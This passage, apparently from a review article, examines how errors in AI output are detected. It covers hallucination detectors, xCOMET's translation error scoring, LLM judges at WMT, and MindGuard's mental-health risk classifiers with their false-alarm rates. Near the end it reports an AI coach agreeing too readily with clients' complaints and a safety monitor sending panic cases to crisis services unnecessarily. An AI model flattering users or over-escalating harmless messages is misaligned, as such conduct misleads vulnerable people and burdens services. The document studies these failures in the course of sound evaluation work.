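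The classifiers also needed training examples in the language they were tested on. When the team trained one version only on English and tested it on Urdu, its AUROC for capitals fell by about a third, to near chance. Training on all five languages largely solved this.

All four models had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so a useful signal of error can remain after that training. The team didn't test the same models before and after it, so the tests don't show whether it makes confidence more or less accurate. AUROC also measures only how well a model's confidence ranks its answers, so a model could score well and still be right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

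The strongest evidence against relying on confidence comes from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They asked two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia questions. When a model answered wrongly, they asked again with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings. For about 62% of the wrong answers, at least one attempt produced the right one. This partly resembles the "bad luck" in translation, but for a typical question of this kind, only 13–17% of the rephrased versions got a correct answer. A majority vote would therefore often still be wrong.

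Another 36% of the errors occurred every time. When Kim and colleagues then invited the model to say "I don't know", it admitted doubt on most of these questions, leaving only 4% of all errors that it still asserted every time.

Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed 34% of the persistent errors under the original definition, and 50% of the small group that remained when the model was invited to express doubt. The second figure is rough because the detectors varied widely, but the most persistent errors still seem to be the ones these detectors are most likely to miss.

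The detectors gave their highest scores to questions on which the model could be prompted to express doubt. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they don't regard expressed uncertainty as hallucination. That seems too harsh, since the detectors scored only the answer to the original question, and most of these models' answers expressed no doubt until the instructions explicitly allowed for it. Flagging a confident falsehood is useful even if the model would have expressed doubt under different instructions.

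Detectors that read a model's internal activity did best on the persistent errors, which fits the results of Datta and colleagues. But only someone with access to the model's internals can use them. Users of a closed model can compare repeated answers or prompt it to say when it is unsure, but neither method will reveal an error that the model repeats with confidence every time.

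## Trained detectors for rare severe errors: xCOMET and MindGuard

A separate model trained to detect errors may catch one that a language model repeats with full confidence. Such a detector needs only the text, so it also works on closed systems. Training data is scarce because the worst errors are also the rarest. *xCOMET* and MindGuard both use artificial examples to make up for the shortage.

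### How xCOMET marks and scores errors

Guerreiro, Rei and their colleagues built xCOMET from XLM-R, an existing network trained on text in many languages. They released two versions, XL with 3.5 billion parameters and XXL with 10.7 billion. xCOMET takes a translation as input, along with its source, a human reference translation, or both. One output layer gives the sentence a quality score, and another labels every token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. Neighbouring error tokens form an error span, which takes the severity of its worst token.

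A formula then turns the spans into a second score between 0 and 1. The penalties come from Multidimensional Quality Metrics, a scheme that professional translators use to mark errors by hand:

penalty = minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors

score = (25 − penalty) / 25, or 0 if the penalty is 25 or more

A translation with one critical and one minor error has a penalty of 11 and a score of 14/25, or 0.56. Three critical errors bring the score to zero.

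The formula counts spans but ignores their length. In one of the paper's examples, XXL correctly marks an entire hallucinated passage about friendly hotel staff as a single critical span. The formula would give that passage 0.60, a higher score than the translation with one critical and one minor error gets. The formula alone would be a poor hallucination detector, so the sentence scores have to compensate. When a reference is available, the final score gives the formula a weight of 2/9 and the sentence scores the other 7/9.

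Training began with about a million translations, each with one overall human rating. The team then moved to 194,000 samples in which individual errors were marked, mostly from the WMT competitions. Only 1% of the errors in the WMT portion were critical. To give the network more bad examples, the team added 16,000 artificial hallucinations and set their quality scores to zero. It made some by replacing the translation with a random sentence or an unrelated one on a similar subject, and others by repeating a short phrase up to ten times ("the island the island the island"). In a last phase, the team used about 25,000 carefully annotated samples and more artificial hallucinations to improve the sentence score.

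### Three tests of xCOMET

On the German–English benchmark, where COMET-QE had missed nearly all the fully detached hallucinations, XXL without a reference reached an AUROC of 0.902 overall and 0.959 for the fully detached ones. Giving it a reference lowered the overall figure to 0.890. The team suspects that the metric relies too much on the reference, which may share some words with a hallucination. The smaller XL did better than XXL on oscillatory hallucinations, scoring 0.944 compared with 0.866.

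LaBSE, which just compares the meaning of source and translation, had already done slightly better on both counts. An operator who only wants to catch detached translations therefore has little reason to prefer xCOMET, though xCOMET also marks errors in otherwise good translations.

To test that ability, the team planted errors in English translations from Chinese and Hebrew. For instance, they changed a price of 200 yuan to 5 yuan, and turned a warning that a text may refer to patents into a statement that it does not. The table shows how often XXL marked no error in the altered Chinese–English translations.

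| Planted error | Altered translations | No error marked |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 498 | 0.2% |
| Swapped number | 313 | 2.9% |
| Swapped name | 519 | 6.9% |
| Added text | 1,516 | 10.7% |
| In-filled words | 1,716 | 17.0% |

The 0.2% corresponds to a single missed negation. The in-filled words came from a program that hid part of the translation and generated new words to fit the gap. The *xCOMET* preprint notes in an appendix that some of these replacements may be close to paraphrases, so part of the 17% may not be misses. XL marked nothing in only 5% of the same translations, which could reflect better detection or more false alarms.

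The third test compared the errors xCOMET marked in ordinary translations with those marked by human annotators. Agreement was measured by character-level F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. xCOMET-XXL scored 0.28 with a reference translation and about 0.26 without one. GPT-4, prompted to mark errors, also scored 0.26.

These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The benchmark only requires the metric to rank whole translations, and a hallucination is wrong almost throughout. In the planted-error test, any mark on the altered translation counts as a success. F1 depends on marking the right characters. Suppose an annotator marks one wrong word of five characters, and the metric marks a 20-character phrase that contains it. The planted-error test would count this as a success, but recall is 100% and precision is 25%, so F1 is only 0.40. XXL's spans overlapped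 the planted error in 90.9% of cases, but it often marked other words too. When it marked several spans in a sentence, it gave them different severities only about 35% of the time.

The planted-error test also can't measure false alarms. The team altered only translations in which xCOMET had previously found no errors. Any new mark was therefore caused by the alteration, but this selection also excludes every sentence that xCOMET would have flagged by mistake. The metric's training data included about 22,000 samples from a collection of similar planted errors. The test also doesn't show how often real systems reverse a negation, or whether their mistakes are as easy to spot as a price of 5 yuan.

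### Metrics and LLM judges in 2025 and 2026

Developers increasingly ask general-purpose LLMs to judge translations. In the 2025 WMT competition, LLM judges were the best at deciding which of two translation systems was better overall (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). They did worse on individual passages, where, to the organisers' surprise, older measures of similarity to a human reference took the top places. Those measures need a reference, so a service translating new text can't use them.

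Marking the exact errors remained the hardest task. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports an F1 of 9–13% for the best WMT25 systems, against 47% for human annotators. The texts and languages were harder than in xCOMET's test, so the low scores don't mean that metrics have become worse. The human score shows that even people agree only roughly on where an error begins and ends.

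Lavie and colleagues also tested whether automatic judges could find catastrophic translations, defined as those that humans scored below 10 out of 100. Many of the Serbian ones were in Latin script instead of the required Cyrillic. A second human annotator detected the catastrophic Serbian translations with an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 with 74% and the trained metric CometKiwi with 55%. For Bhojpuri, an Indian language, the second annotator reached 78% and GPT-4.1 only 39%. The organisers chose each judge's threshold on the test data itself, so the automatic scores are, if anything, too high.

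A metric can also lose its value as a check once developers have used it to train translation systems. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been trained this way, the correlation between COMET's system rankings and human rankings rose from 0.71 to 0.77.

For 2026, WMT (2026) introduced a simpler task, identifying passages with no errors. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry that asks GPT-5.4 for a quality score without making it list errors or give reasons. During development, Garland and Berger discarded any prompt that ranked translations no better than xCOMET-XL and CometKiwi did. For Northern Sámi, which neither speaks, they had to plant errors in half of a 2,000-passage set, and they call the result "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset".

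### Using quality scores to decide which translations need more work

A score can be useful even if the metric can't say exactly which words are wrong. In *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025), Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues used reference-free metrics to decide when to pay for a larger model:

1. A small model translates every input.
2. The metric scores each translation.
3. The larger model retranslates those with the lowest scores.

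The combined system matched the larger model's quality while sending it only 30 to 50% of the inputs. This requires the metric to rank translations well enough that the larger model redoes most of the poor ones. Equal average quality doesn't guarantee equal safety, though, because if the metric gives a fluent hallucination a high score, the larger model never receives that sentence.

### MindGuard

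The classifiers in *MindGuard* apply the same approach to conversations about mental health. They consider the earlier conversation and label each user message as safe, a sign of self-harm risk, or a sign of risk to others. They don't check the chatbot's replies, so they would miss false or harmful advice given in response to a safe message.

The distinction is hard to draw with keywords. "I'm drowning in work" is safe. Sword Health, which developed MindGuard, gives "She pushes me, so I push her back" as a message that may point to elder abuse. Too many false alarms also do harm, because people who get a crisis message whenever they mention despair may stop talking about it.

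Real crisis messages are scarce, so Farinhas and colleagues wrote roughly 300 scenarios with clinical experts and had one LLM play the patient and another the therapist. The patient LLM also labelled the patient's messages, using the majority vote of five attempts. This produced 5,812 training messages, 38% of them labelled unsafe. The labelling model could read the whole conversation, including later messages, while MindGuard has to judge each message as it arrives.

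To create the test data, ten psychologists played patients in chats with an AI therapist, and three others labelled 1,134 of their messages. They marked 3.7%, or about 42 messages, as unsafe.

| Classifier | AUROC | False positive rate at 90% recall | False positive rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard 8B | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard 4B | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
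| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |

Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are general-purpose safety classifiers. The AUROC values are close, but at 90% recall MindGuard 8B raises fewer than half as many false alarms as Llama Guard 3 8B.

The sample has only 42 unsafe messages. At 90% recall the classifier catches about 38 of them, and one more miss would lower recall by over two percentage points. If the messages were independent, a 95% confidence interval for recall would run from roughly 78% to 96%. The real interval is probably wider, because the messages come from only 17 conversations and so aren't independent.

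The team also had an LLM play patients whose risk emerged gradually, in 725 conversations with an AI therapist. When GLM-4.6 was the therapist, it failed to give a safety response in 25.1% of them. With MindGuard 4B flagging messages, this fell to 7.6%, a larger drop than with any of the general classifiers. But GLM-4.6 also graded the conversations and had labelled MindGuard's training data. A kind of risk that GLM-4.6 fails to recognise could therefore be missed in the training labels, the therapy and the grading.

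### What the false alarms would look like in a real service

The test set contains about 1,092 safe messages, so a false positive rate of 3.1% means 34 false alarms. Another 38 alarms are correct, which is slightly more than half of the total. Raising recall to 95% would catch about two more unsafe messages and add 25 false alarms.

Unsafe messages are probably much rarer in everyday use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, or 1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 2.2%.

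That rate is per conversation, while MindGuard classifies individual messages. Conversations in its test set had about 17 user messages, and those with at least one unsafe message had 2.5 unsafe messages on average. If Ash's conversations followed the same pattern, about 0.15% of messages would be unsafe. The table applies MindGuard 8B's test results to 100,000 messages at different base rates.

| Share of messages that are unsafe | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
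|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (test set) | 3,330 | 2,985 | 53% |
| 1% | 900 | 3,069 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 3,097 | 3% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 3.1% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. The actual false positive rate could be lower than 3.1%, because real users' everyday messages may be easier to recognise as safe. It would have to be measured on the service's own traffic.

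Whether 3% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If the chatbot gently asks whether the user is safe, 34 unnecessary questions for every correct one may be tolerable, but the same ratio of unnecessary calls to an emergency service would not be.

Stamatis and colleagues got a better ratio by judging whole conversations. They had an LLM review each conversation four times and flagged those it marked at least three times. In the random sample, they flagged 11 conversations, including all six that clinicians had confirmed. But this review comes after the conversation, too late to change the chatbot's reply.

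In their larger audit, the LLM flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations. Ash's own live safety classifier had detected 456 of these, and clinicians confirmed risk in 80 of the other 344. Even if all 456 detections were correct, the classifier caught only about 85% of the real cases in this group. The chatbot itself still provided crisis resources in 77 of the 80 missed cases.

### Adding a second check

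One way to reduce false alarms is to recheck each flag before acting on it. In the 2026 follow-up to MindGuard, Areias and colleagues added a "pass-gate", which checks whether a flagged message meets clinical criteria for a safety response. Ambiguous statements first lead to a clarifying question, and hypothetical discussions don't automatically count as a risk.

On Aegis 2.0, a public dataset with human labels, the pass-gate cut the false positive rate from 10% to 1.6%, while recall fell slightly, from 88.8% to 87.7%. If those rates held at a base rate of 0.1%, the share of flags that were correct would rise from about 0.9% to 5%. On CRADLE Bench, another labelled dataset, the false positive rate fell only from 7.5% to 5.9%.

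The full system did less well on individual messages in the study's simulated conversations. It detected only 57% of the unsafe messages, although 80% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. A system can flag a conversation correctly after missing several warning signs, and that delay could matter for someone in immediate danger.

### Checking the chatbot's replies

Other developers do check what the chatbot writes. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik et al., 2026) describes an AI coach that therapy clients had used in about 350,000 conversations. A separate LLM scores every conversation for qualities such as safety, empathy and effectiveness, and clinicians review a sample weighted towards low scores. The clinicians confirmed problems about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones.

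That makes the scores useful for deciding what to read first, but readers can't tell from the ratio alone what share of flags are correct. If 2% of unflagged conversations were poor, about 8% of flagged ones would be. If 20% of unflagged conversations were poor, 80% of flagged ones would be.

Human review also found faults in the system as a whole. The coach agreed too readily with clients' complaints about other people, partly because it kept so much of the earlier conversation in memory. Scult and colleagues shortened the memory, and the problem diminished. Reviewers also noticed the safety monitor sending people with panic symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the team adjusted the monitor's thresholds.
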